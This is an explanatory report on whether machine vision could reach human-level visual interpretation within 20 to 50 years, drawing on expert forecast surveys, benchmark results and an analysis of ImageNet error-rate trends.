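# Could Machine Perception Reach Human-Level Visual Interpretation Within 20 to 50 Years?

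## What the question asks

Machine perception is the branch of artificial intelligence that turns signals from cameras, microphones and other sensors into information about the world. Its largest field, computer vision, works on images and video. It groups the photographs on a phone by whose face appears in them, tracks players in sports and helps cars detect other cars. In recent years it has also produced multimodal models, which are language models (the kind of program behind chatbots) that accept pictures as well as text and answer questions about the pictures in ordinary sentences. The question is whether such systems could come to interpret what they see as well as people do, and whether 20 to 50 years is a sensible range. The answer depends heavily on what counts as interpreting, what counts as human-level, and which year the range is counted from.

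Researchers have misjudged the difficulty of seeing before. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT proposed a Summer Vision Project, apparently as one summer's work for ten students, which outlined many tasks that the field still works on. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, explained the error in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Most visual processing happens outside awareness, so seeing feels effortless and people assume it is easy to program, whereas they notice the effort of playing chess or trying to prove a theorem. Yet a very large part of the cerebral cortex processes visual information.

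### What one photograph contains

Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, analyzed a photograph he found funny. A man is weighing himself in a hallway. Barack Obama, then president, has put a foot lightly on the scale without the man noticing, and people in the background are amused. A viewer gets the joke in about half a second.

Most people think of computer vision as naming what is in an image (here, people, suits, a hallway and a scale), which researchers call image recognition. Even naming the scale takes some inference, because it covers only a few white pixels that blend into the background. A viewer finds it partly from the man's pose and from knowing what people do with scales. The next tasks are locating and counting. The hallway contains three mirrors, so some of the "people" are reflections, and a count that ignores the mirrors will be too high.

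A viewer also perceives depth. Infinitely many arrangements of objects in space could have produced the same flat photograph, but a viewer sees that Obama's foot is on the scale and not just near it in the picture. Understanding a scene in depth also involves inferring things that are hard or impossible to see. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dog standing on a glass table in a kitchen. The table is barely visible, but people conclude that it must be there because the dog would otherwise be floating in mid-air.

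Once a viewer has located the objects in space, they can work out that the man is standing on the scale and that part of someone else's foot is on it too. From these relations they can infer the event, a prank during a weighing. They also expect a foot pressing on a scale to raise the reading. The rest of the interpretation depends on understanding what people know and feel. The man does not know about the foot, the reading will soon puzzle him, people tend to be touchy about their weight, and the onlookers are already laughing at the confusion they expect.

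Researchers disagree about how much of this belongs to vision. The neuroscientist David Marr gave the field its classic definition, finding out "what" is "where". By that definition, a system need only name and locate the people, the mirrors and the scale. Zhu and colleagues think the definition is too narrow, since function, physical cause and intention shape a scene without appearing in its pixels. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) distinguishes the two abilities in its title and tests the second with 290,000 questions about film scenes. Of these, 38% ask why or how, and 13% require reasoning about time, such as what might come next.

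Malik rejects the line between perception and cognition altogether. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his own car responded wrongly to a skateboarder because it could not predict what a skateboarder, as opposed to a pedestrian, was going to do. A driver needs to anticipate what is about to happen, whether that skill is called perception or cognition. The narrow definition is useful because names and positions are easy to grade and are enough for searching a photo library. But a machine that could only list the contents of the hallway would not have interpreted the picture in the ordinary sense. Visual interpretation therefore means working out what is present, where it is, how things relate, what is happening and what will probably happen next.

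Separating the layers is still useful because machines fail at them separately. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed answers from 24 models by cause. In 53% of them, the model misread something visible, and in 41% it made a wrong inference about something the picture does not show. Only 5% were failures of logic, where the model had the visual facts right but drew a bad conclusion from them.

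### From pixels to an answer

A computer represents a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, has three numbers for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, describe the basic problem of computer vision as connecting these numbers to a concept such as "dog" or "banana".

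A neural network passes those numbers through many layers of simple calculations. Each unit in the first layer takes the numbers from a small patch of the image, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results and passes the total on if it is above zero. With suitable weights, a unit gives a large total wherever dark meets light, so it detects edges. The next layer does the same sort of arithmetic on the first layer's outputs and can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and contours. Later layers respond to parts of objects and then to whole objects, and the last layer scores each possible label.

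A training program sets the weights. It starts them at random, feeds in a picture that somebody has labelled, and measures how far the network's scores are from the right answer. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions with many pictures, the network also gives good answers on pictures outside the training set. The method is old, but Yann LeCun, one of its pioneers, recalls in *Helping robots see the big picture* that in the 1980s even supercomputers were too slow to process the millions of labelled images it needed. Faster machines and ImageNet, a collection of 15 million labelled images, changed that in 2012.

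A network of this kind can label the scale. To build a system that can also answer questions about it, engineers join a vision network to a language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text. In a typical design, they cut the picture into small squares (196 for the image above, if each square is 16 pixels wide), and the vision network turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. The words of the question also become tokens, so the language model can process the picture and the question together. A step called attention then lets each token draw information from the others, so the word "scale" in a question can draw on the squares that show a scale. The model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, chooses a piece, adds it to the answer and repeats the process.

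An older and simpler design, the dual encoder, turns the picture and each candidate caption into separate lists of numbers and picks the closest match. As *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out, a dual encoder therefore finishes with the picture before the question arrives, while a multimodal model of the newer design processes the picture and question together.

In his 2012 post, Karpathy asked how anyone would even begin to gather data on such things as how a scale works. The language half also supplies much of this knowledge, because text is full of remarks about scales, pranks and people who worry about their weight. It is harder to say whether knowledge from text can stand in for experience of objects and bodies.

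### Three meanings of "human-level"

Developers who announce that a system has reached human level usually mean that it has matched people's average score on some task. This claim is the easiest to check, but also the easiest to satisfy, because the result depends on which questions the test contains and how people had to take it. Kang and colleagues compared 20 models with people on the same pictures under two conditions. Thirteen of the models outscored people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 outscored people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked.

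A stronger claim is that a machine matches people's reliability across the whole range of everyday scenes, including rare and awkward ones. High average accuracy is weak evidence for this because even a small error rate makes mistakes likely over many scenes. If a system interprets 99% of scenes correctly and its errors fall at random, it will get through 100 scenes without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.99% accuracy, it would do so about 99% of the time.

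Most of the work may lie in the last few percent of accuracy. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Malik described a "fallacy of the successful first step". In many vision problems, he said, the first 50% of a solution takes a minute, 90% takes a day, 99% may take five years, and 99.99% may not come in one's lifetime. These figures are a rule of thumb, not measurements, but they explain why a good demonstration is weak evidence of when machines will reach human level. The accuracy needed also depends on the use, since a car that misreads a scene at 60 miles an hour can kill someone, while a few wrong pictures in an image search hurt nobody.

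People are not perfectly reliable either, and there is little data on how unreliable they are. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people find easy, arranged them in groups of four close variants, and gave models repeated tries at each one. Four people also answered one question from each group. They were right 90.8% of the time, and a reviewer attributed every miss to the person rather than the question. This average is useful, but it doesn't show how often one person would get all four variants right on several tries, which is the figure needed for comparison with the models' consistency.

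The third meaning is seeing in a brain-like way, with similar errors, similar internal processing and learning from similar experience. Machines clearly differ from people in at least some of these ways. Kelly and colleagues found that counting objects and reading text in images are among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models, while the reverse is true of logical deduction. In the brain, signals run backwards as well as forwards between visual areas. The 2019 Quanta Magazine article *Computers and Humans 'See' Differently. Does It Matter?* links this kind of difference to the double take, in which a person reaches a jarring conclusion and looks again. Malik thinks a sixteen-year-old can learn to drive in a short course because most of the necessary visual knowledge was probably in place by the age of two.

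Human-level visual interpretation may not require machines to see the way brains do. The computer scientist John Tsotsos treated brain-like seeing as a precondition in the Quanta Magazine article, where he argued that "the wall is coming" because machines learn so differently from people. Multimodal models have since gone well beyond the classification tasks that he called low-hanging fruit, so this difference did not prevent that progress, though it may still prevent success on harder tasks. Differences in wiring are even weaker evidence of a limit. Malik noted that engineers can unroll a network with three rounds of feedback into a one-way network three times as deep that computes the same thing. He also mentioned the usual comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings, though his own bet was on machines that learn the way a child does.

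Machines can match the average human score on one test, interpret everyday scenes reliably, and resemble the brain at very different times. They may never do the last, and that may matter little. Malik's preferred test of scene understanding was a really good aid for a blind person. Such a device would have to be reliable in kitchens, on stairs and at road crossings, but its user would not care whether it worked like a brain. Reliability across everyday scenes is the most natural reading of "human-level visual interpretation". It requires more than matching an average on one test, but it doesn't require resembling the brain.

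### When the window opens and closes

The dates covered by "20 to 50 years" depend on when the count starts. Counted from 2015, the window runs from 2035 to 2065. Counted from December 2026, it runs from 2046 to 2076, which overlaps the first window by 19 years. Someone who said "20 to 50 years" in 2015 and has not changed their mind should now say "9 to 39 years". Repeating the original phrase would make the forecast 11 years later, perhaps unintentionally.

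Using other people's estimates also requires converting them to calendar dates and checking what each person was estimating. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015), Potter, a neuroengineer, gave over a hundred years for a robot butler that could pass as human, which means after 2115. A computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* (2022) said "50 plus years" for general AI, or 2072 at the earliest. Asked in 2020 whether human-level intelligence would come within 20 years, or by 2040, Malik said no but called his answer a wild guess. All three were estimating something much broader than visual interpretation, so none of their estimates directly supports a window for vision. Both versions of the window would also prove too pessimistic if machines became as reliable as people in 2032.

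As of December 2026, the best multimodal models can answer open questions about almost any photograph. The leading model answers 97.8% of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try, but the questions come in groups of four variants, and it answers all four correctly on every try in only 92.4% of the groups. Visual perception accounts for 73% of models' wrong answers on this exam. Harder perceptual tests leave more room for improvement. Before an update to *HumanSightBench* (2026) added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had gotten the same 461 of its 2,876 items wrong in all three runs.

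Several kinds of evidence bear on how long the rest will take. Expert forecasts record informed opinion, and the older ones can now be checked against what happened. Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers, show how fast machines improve at whatever the items test. Extending such a trend requires a guess about its shape, and the neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* warned that a curve that later levels off looks exponential at the start. Learning experiments measure how much visual experience a machine needs to acquire a skill, and how that compares with a child's. Testing people and models on the same images shows whether they make the same mistakes, which is better evidence about whether models see the way brains do than an average score is.

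The most useful tests of reliability use questions that people find easy, or ask about events, physical causes and intentions, because these tests show at which layers machines still fail. Deployment in hospitals, cars and robots gives a record of performance on scenes that nobody picked out in advance, which no test can provide. Models of the brain's visual system show how much of biological vision researchers can already reproduce. They also raise the question of whether reproducing one small function of a brain brings general intelligence any closer.

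## Forecasts by experts, and how earlier ones turned out

Hardly any expert has put a date on human-level visual interpretation. Most forecasts are about a narrower ability, such as naming objects, or a much broader one, such as doing every human job. Some of the best-known forecasts give no date. Several forecasts are now old enough to check, and some of these were too optimistic while others were too pessimistic.

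### Early guesses about vision

Papert's 1966 proposal was in effect a very short-term forecast. Its final goal, set for the end of August, was a program that could name the objects in a scene by matching them to a list of known objects. The students would start with simple things like balls and bricks against a plain background. Programs still recognized objects badly in ordinary photographs in 2010, 44 years later. The proposal was a work plan for summer students, not a considered prediction, and Papert may have hoped for less than he wrote down. Still, he badly underestimated the difficulty of image recognition, which has turned out to be one of the easier parts of visual interpretation.

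Karpathy was more pessimistic in 2012, when he ended the title of his post about the Obama photograph with "we are really, really far away". He gave no date, so nobody can score his forecast. If he meant many decades, he was too pessimistic about answering questions on photographs, which multimodal models now do well, though he could still be right about reliability. He listed many kinds of knowledge that computers lacked, but the length of the list was a poor guide to the time needed, because training on text supplied much of that knowledge at once.

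Potter thought a convincing robot butler was over a hundred years away because of how complex he believed the brain to be. He told AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, that the brain is much more complex than the futurist Ray Kurzweil seems to believe, so duplicating human intelligence will take far longer than Kurzweil predicts. He also found it hard to name cases where neuroscience had helped with AI's higher-level ideas. He blamed a lack of collaboration between the two fields, and thought progress could be much faster if more people worked across them, so his forecast depends partly on how much the fields collaborate. A butler also needs dexterous hands and a convincing manner, so the forecast could still hold even if a machine interpreted everyday scenes as reliably as a person in 2040.

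The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* estimated "50 plus years" for AI that could replace people in all current jobs, but gave no estimate for vision. When the interviewer asked whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand, the neuroscientist said "I don't know". The interviewer may also have influenced the figure by asking earlier for a picture of the world "50-plus years into the future".

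### Hanson's method

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson proposed estimating when AI would reach human-level ability by asking experts about past progress instead of asking them for dates. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and a conference on probability in AI made him consider how far the field had come since. He began asking people with about twenty years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in that time, and whether progress had sped up.

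The calculation assumes progress at a constant speed. If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in T years, the whole distance takes T/f years, and T/f − T of them remain. Hanson's own guess for probability-related AI was 5 to 10% in twenty years. The whole distance would then take 200 years at 10%, with 180 remaining, or 400 years at 5%, with 380 remaining.

The method is attractive because it asks specialists about the past of their own subfield, which they know far better than the future of AI. Hanson also asked people to judge their field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. People looking back can easily redraw a field's boundaries around the parts that went well, which would make progress look faster than it was.

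The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at the conference was Video In Sentences Out, a vision system that wrote sentences describing simple videos. Human judges rated the sentence true in 601 of 2,247 video-sentence pairs (26.7%) and thought it described a salient event in only 178 (7.9%). Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive" given the difficulty of the problem. The results are a useful record of what machines could do in the year of Karpathy's post.

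Hanson's list has one answer about vision. In September 2014 Timothy Meese, who studies the early stages of visual processing in people, estimated about 5% progress in his field over twenty years, with a noticeable slowdown. At a constant rate, the remaining 95% would take another 380 years, until 2394.

Constant speed is a large assumption, and the same 5% gives very different forecasts without it. If speed doubles every ten years, each twenty-year period covers four times as much as the one before. The field then covers 5%, 20% and 80% in three successive periods, and reaches human level in just under 40 more years. If progress instead slows down, as Meese reported, and each period covers half as much as the one before, the total approaches 10% but never passes it, so the field never reaches human level.

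It's also unclear what Meese was measuring. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists his subfield as "early human vision processing" alongside various branches of AI. But he studies how people see, so his 5% may describe how well scientists understand human vision, and it could still be a reasonable estimate of that. As an estimate about machines, it looks too low. At a quarter of a percent a year, machine vision would have covered only about 8% of the distance to human level between 1994 and 2026, yet systems can now answer open questions about almost any photograph.

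The forecasts for language are a cleaner test, because the people Hanson asked worked on machines. In 2013 Claire Cardie said that natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human level in her twenty years in the field, which implies 80 more years and human-level ability in 2093. Peter Norvig agreed the next year. At that pace the field would now be about a third of the way there, which will seem too low to anyone who has used a recent chatbot. In 2016 Henry Kautz put the figure for language at only 10%, but he also said he had seen a noticeable acceleration in the previous five years, which turned out to be a much better guide to later progress than the 10%.

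### Why the answers run from 24 years to 372

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) later applied Hanson's arithmetic to his own sample and to a larger survey of machine learning researchers that AI Impacts had run in 2016. The analysis counts from 2020 and assumes that human-level AI arrives when the middle subfield reaches human level.

| Who answered | Answers | Median years left in 2020 | Implied year |
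|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

The figure of 372 years looks more precise than it is. An answer of "5%" to Hanson in 2012 implies 400 years for the whole distance, and subtracting the 20 years already gone and the eight between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372. An answer of "10%" would have given 172, so a small change in a rough guess moves the date by two centuries.

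Differences in respondents' experience explain much of the gap between the two surveys. Hanson asked only people with about twenty years in their field, while respondents to the 2016 survey could report on however long they had worked in theirs. This affects the forecasts when progress is uneven. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance from 1996 to 2011 and another 10% from 2011 to 2016. A researcher who joined in 1996 has seen 15% in twenty years, so the formula gives 113 more years. A colleague who joined in 2011 has seen the field cover 10 of the remaining 95 points in five years, so the formula gives about 43. Their forecasts differ by 70 years even if they agree on how much progress the field made in each period.

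AI Impacts suggests this explanation and another, that newer researchers overrate the progress they have seen. A later result favours the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a much bigger AI Impacts survey from 2023 that also asked people directly when machines would outperform humans at every task. Time in the field made no significant difference to the answers. If veterans were simply more pessimistic, or newcomers more easily impressed, their answers should have differed there too. The two surveys had different respondents, so this evidence is only suggestive.

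The samples also came from different fields. Hanson's included people from analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, while AI Impacts approached only machine learning researchers for the 2016 survey, and their methods were working best at the time. The median for people with twenty years' experience comes from eight answers, so a couple of different respondents could have shifted it by decades.

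People don't seem to have a very exact idea of the fractions they report. Those who named a whole discipline, such as machine learning or deep learning, gave answers that imply 32 more years until human level, compared with 44 for those who named a narrow subfield. The estimate for the whole discipline should be at least as long, since machine learning as a whole can hardly reach human level before its parts do.

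The choice between the long and short estimates depends on whether the fast progress of the 2010s was temporary. So far it seems to have continued. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it. When Grace and colleagues repeated the calculation with the 2023 answers, the median was 19 years, or 2042, and 60% of respondents again reported faster progress in the second half. If progress keeps accelerating, the 2042 estimate will be too late.

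None of this gives a date for vision in particular. The 2016 respondents included people who named computer vision, image processing or visual perception as their field, but AI Impacts reported no separate median for them. At most, the lesson for vision is about method, since the same beliefs about the past can lead to an estimate in decades or in centuries.

### Visual milestones in the surveys

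The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 also asked about particular tasks, which relate much more closely to vision. For the 2023 survey, the organizers offered $50 each to researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before, and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Each person considered four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates.

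For each task, a respondent gave three year-probability pairs. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each respondent's three points and then averaged the curves. The forecast date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

Three of the tasks are plainly visual:

- **Recognizing an object seen once.** The system sees one labelled image of a new object, such as a platypus, and must then recognize that kind of object in real scenes "to the extent that a typical human can", in a wide variety of settings.
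- **Building a 3D scene from video.** The system sees a short video of a scene and must construct a 3D model good enough to make a realistic video from a substantially different angle. The example is a walk through a house, remade along a very different path.
- **Grouping unfamiliar objects.** The system must sort images of objects it has never seen into the right classes, after training on labelled images of completely different classes.

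In 2023 the respondents gave all three tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033. They expected the grouping task first, then the 3D task, then recognition from a single image. Among respondents asked to name a year for a fixed probability, the typical estimate for the 3D task fell by 1.9 years between 2022 and 2023. The estimates fell by 1.2 years for recognition from a single image and 0.2 years for grouping, but these changes are small enough to be noise.

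Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later, even though the forecast date for human-level performance at everything had moved earlier. Someone who answers "about ten years" in every survey will move the date later without having learned anything new. The organizers also kept tasks on the list whether or not machines could already do them, so a future date doesn't prove that machines couldn't yet do the task.

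It is hard to say whether machines have met the visual milestones, because a task counted as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab would choose to. A task can therefore be feasible even if no one has done it and no product or paper shows that it is possible.

The 3D task comes closest to a clear yes. Since 2020, researchers have had methods such as neural radiance fields, which fit a 3D model to ordinary footage of a scene and can render convincing views from new positions. The views are best near the original camera's path. A walk through the house along a very different path will include surfaces the camera never filmed. The system has to invent these, and whether the result is "realistic" depends on whether the judge wants a plausible house or the actual one.

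A user can show a current multimodal model one labelled photograph and ask it to find the same kind of object in other images. This is not a fair test of recognition from a single image if the object is already in the training data, and these models learn from enormous collections of web images that include many platypuses. A fair test needs objects that appear nowhere in the training data, shown half-hidden, badly lit and at odd angles, because people can recognise objects in those conditions. The grouping task has the same difficulty. Current systems can probably do both tasks for most everyday objects, but the milestones require success with objects that are new to the system, which is harder to establish.

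### Forecasts with a score

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, avoided these arguments in 2021 by having forecasters predict numbers. In a contest he organized, they estimated the best score any system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark required systems to recognize actions in short video clips. Another tested adversarial robustness, the ability to label a picture correctly after somebody has altered it very slightly to fool the system. The other two consisted of competition mathematics problems and exam questions on many subjects.

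After the first year, scores in mathematics were far above the forecast, and robustness was the only one of the four to fall short. The forecasters underestimated progress in answering questions correctly and overestimated progress in staying correct when someone deliberately alters an image, usually in ways a person would not notice. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* cited the same weakness as a reason to worry that vision networks "are not really doing what we think they're doing". One year's result on one benchmark is thin evidence, but the shortfall fits the general pattern that reliability comes more slowly than a high average score. Everyday scenes do not contain an attacker who adjusts pixels, so a system could be reliable in a kitchen and still fail this test.

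A more recent forecast went wrong much faster. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) to forecast the length of the software tasks AI could complete by the end of the year. Length meant the time a human expert needs for the task, and the AI had to succeed 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the record roughly doubled in under three weeks, when forecasters had expected that to take eight months.

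The experts in this case were forecasting only eight months ahead, with current data and a precise measure. Forecasts of vision in 2050 have none of these advantages. The comparison is imperfect, because this case concerned software rather than vision, and a single release can always come earlier than expected.

### The 2026 panel and the wording of questions

The same survey produced some of the most recent expert dates for a broad milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute published them in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

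The panel members estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of them would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, but with a 50% chance by 2047 if it happens.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI comes at all, so the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not is later. An 80% chance of AGI this century, times a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, is a 40% chance by 2050. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional date is about 2057. This is approximate because it treats the medians as if one person had given them all.

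Both 2050 and 2057 fall within the 2046 to 2076 window, but they support it only loosely. AGI in this sense would need to be very good at certain kinds of seeing, because professionals in office jobs look at charts, drawings and medical scans. It would not need to notice a loose stair carpet or guess what a skateboarder is about to do. Everyday visual interpretation could arrive well before such a system because it is a smaller task, or after it because a car or a household robot has to perceive a moving world in real time.

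Forecasts also depend on the milestone and on who is forecasting. Grace and colleagues note that the median date for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was 2039 in 2023 but had fallen to 2031 by 2025. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a date about two decades after 2031.

The same group of people can give very different dates for nearly the same thing. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do so for every *occupation*. The two dates should be about the same, since an occupation consists largely of tasks. The forecast year for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

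The cause of this gap is uncertain. People in the occupations group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that the word "occupation" may have made people think of physical work, or of when employers would actually adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. If thinking of physical work explains part of the gap, forecasts about vision could be affected in the same way, because a forecaster who takes "human-level vision" to mean captioning photographs will give an earlier date than one who imagines the work of a roofer or a bus driver.

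The format of the question also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts gave half of its respondents a probability and asked for a year, and gave the other half a year and asked for a probability. The 50% point for machines being able to do every task was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two to get the published date of 2047.

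Recent events also affect experts' forecasts. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by autumn 2023 the date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Some of this change was surely a sensible response to new evidence. But if researchers had foreseen such systems, they would have changed their forecasts before the release.

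Averaging many forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, so the average of a large survey is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it. Averaging cannot cancel an error that everyone shares, whether it comes from the wording of the question or from a common failure to anticipate acceleration. The survey's answer shifted by 17 years depending on whether the question asked about years or probabilities, which is more than half the 30-year width of the 20-to-50-year window.

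## Extending the trend in image recognition scores

Forecasters can use test scores to predict progress without asking experts for their opinions. They plot the past scores, assume a shape for the curve and read off the year in which it reaches the human score. The easiest way to judge this method is to try it on a trend that has already finished. The ImageNet competition is a well-documented example from computer vision, in which machines' scores rose from far below the human baseline to just above it between 2010 and 2015.

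### The competition and its scores

Each year the organizers gave competitors about 1.2 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories, such as "strawberry", "restaurant" and "Bedlington terrier". Competitors trained their systems on these photographs, then ran them on test photographs whose labels the organizers withheld.

The organizers could provide only one label per photograph, even when it showed several things. If the label is "strawberry" but the picture also shows an apple, a system that answers "apple" is not really wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the organizers' solution, which is to let a system make five guesses and count the photograph as correct if any of them matches the label. The top-5 error is the share of photographs on which all five guesses miss. Five random guesses would miss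 99.5% of the time.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% |

Most claims about human-level performance on ImageNet are based on one trained person's 5.1% error on a sample of the test photographs. In February 2015, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft reported a lower error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). The same team won that year's competition with networks of up to 152 layers, which they describe in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015).

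AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that machines took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, then only three more to reach that of a trained one. The first figure is a minimum because it counts from LeNet, a 1998 network, and earlier systems probably existed. The untrained level is the median error of five people who took the test, which was 19%. AlexNet was the first system in the competition to beat that.

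The five people's error rates ranged from 11% to 26%. The 2011 winner did slightly better than the weakest of them, while the strongest stayed ahead until 2014. Machines therefore took about four years to go from the level of the weakest person in this small group to that of the strongest, a trained annotator. This pace may not carry over to other visual tasks, because people vary widely on ImageNet partly because few of them know the names of dog breeds. Nearly all sighted adults can interpret an ordinary kitchen, so the human range on that task is probably much narrower, and how quickly machines cross it is little help in predicting when they will reach it.

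### A forecast from two points

Suppose a forecaster had tried to predict, just after the 2011 competition, when machines would reach the human error rate of 5.1%. (This assumes some hindsight, because nobody had measured the human score yet.) The winning error had fallen from 28.2% to 25.8% in a year, or 2.4 points. At that rate, the remaining 20.7 points would take 8.6 years, and machines would reach 5.1% in about 2020.

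The straight line can't continue forever, because it would reach zero error in late 2021 and then go negative. The forecaster might instead assume that the error shrinks by the same proportion every year, which means that its logarithm falls in a straight line. Going from 28.2% to 25.8% is a reduction of 8.5%. At that rate, getting from 25.8% to 5.1% would take ln(5.1/25.8) ÷ ln(25.8/28.2), or about 18 years, which gives 2029.

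Another option is to extend the trend in photographs classified per mistake, which is the reciprocal of the error rate. The winner classified 3.55 photographs per mistake in 2010 and 3.88 in 2011, a gain of 0.33. If that gain repeated every year, reaching an error rate of 5.1%, or 19.6 photographs per mistake, would take almost 48 years, until 2059.

| What changes by equal steps | Forecast error for 2012 | Year the error reaches 5.1% |
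|---|---|---|
| The error | 23.4% | 2020 |
| Its logarithm | 23.6% | 2029 |
| Its reciprocal | 23.8% | 2059 |

All three curves pass exactly through both data points, and their predictions for 2012 differ by less than half a point. The scores available in 2011 gave no basis for choosing between them, yet the dates they give for reaching human level span 39 years. Machines reached it in 2015, earlier than any of the curves predicted.

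Of the three extrapolations, the straight line came closest, because it was the most optimistic and progress was about to speed up. But it has the weakest justification, and there are good reasons to prefer the logarithm or the reciprocal. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* points out that cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so the raw error rate is unlikely to fall in equal steps.

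The slope was also uncertain. The organizers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between 2010 and 2011, partly because some, such as "New Zealand beach", were hard to locate in a picture. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the years comparable because the size of the dataset stayed about the same. Still, new categories could easily move the error by a percentage point. If the 2011 winner's error had been 24.8%, the straight line would have given 2017 and the reciprocal 2043. With an error of 26.8%, they would have given 2026 and 2097.

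Two more years of data would have helped a great deal. The same calculation with the 2012 and 2013 winners gives dates between 2014 and 2018, whichever scale the forecaster chooses. By then the error only had to fall by a little over half, compared with four-fifths in 2011, and the assumed shape of the curve matters much less when the target is close. Forecasts that run for 20 to 50 years have a distant target, as the 2011 forecast did, so they depend heavily on the assumed shape.

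### What AlexNet changed

The winners of 2010 and 2011 relied on features that people had designed by hand. Researchers worked out which patterns of edges and texture a program should measure, and a learning algorithm then used those measurements to choose a label. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, was a neural network with 60 million weights that learned its own features from the pixels. (Some accounts give its error as 15.3%, which is the score of a version that the team trained on extra data.)

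The runner-up in 2012 used the older approach and had an error of 26.2%. Without AlexNet, the winning errors for the first three years would have been 28.2%, 25.8% and 26.2%, and a forecaster might have concluded that progress had stopped. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep neural networks, and 24 teams took part, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined.

AI Impacts calculated how far ahead of the earlier trend AlexNet was. The error rate fell 9.4 points, from 25.8% to 16.4%, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year. It took one year, so AlexNet was about three years ahead. On a logarithmic scale it was four years ahead, and on a reciprocal scale six. AI Impacts calls the shape of the trend "entirely ambiguous" because there is so little earlier data, so even the size of a past jump depends on the choice of scale.

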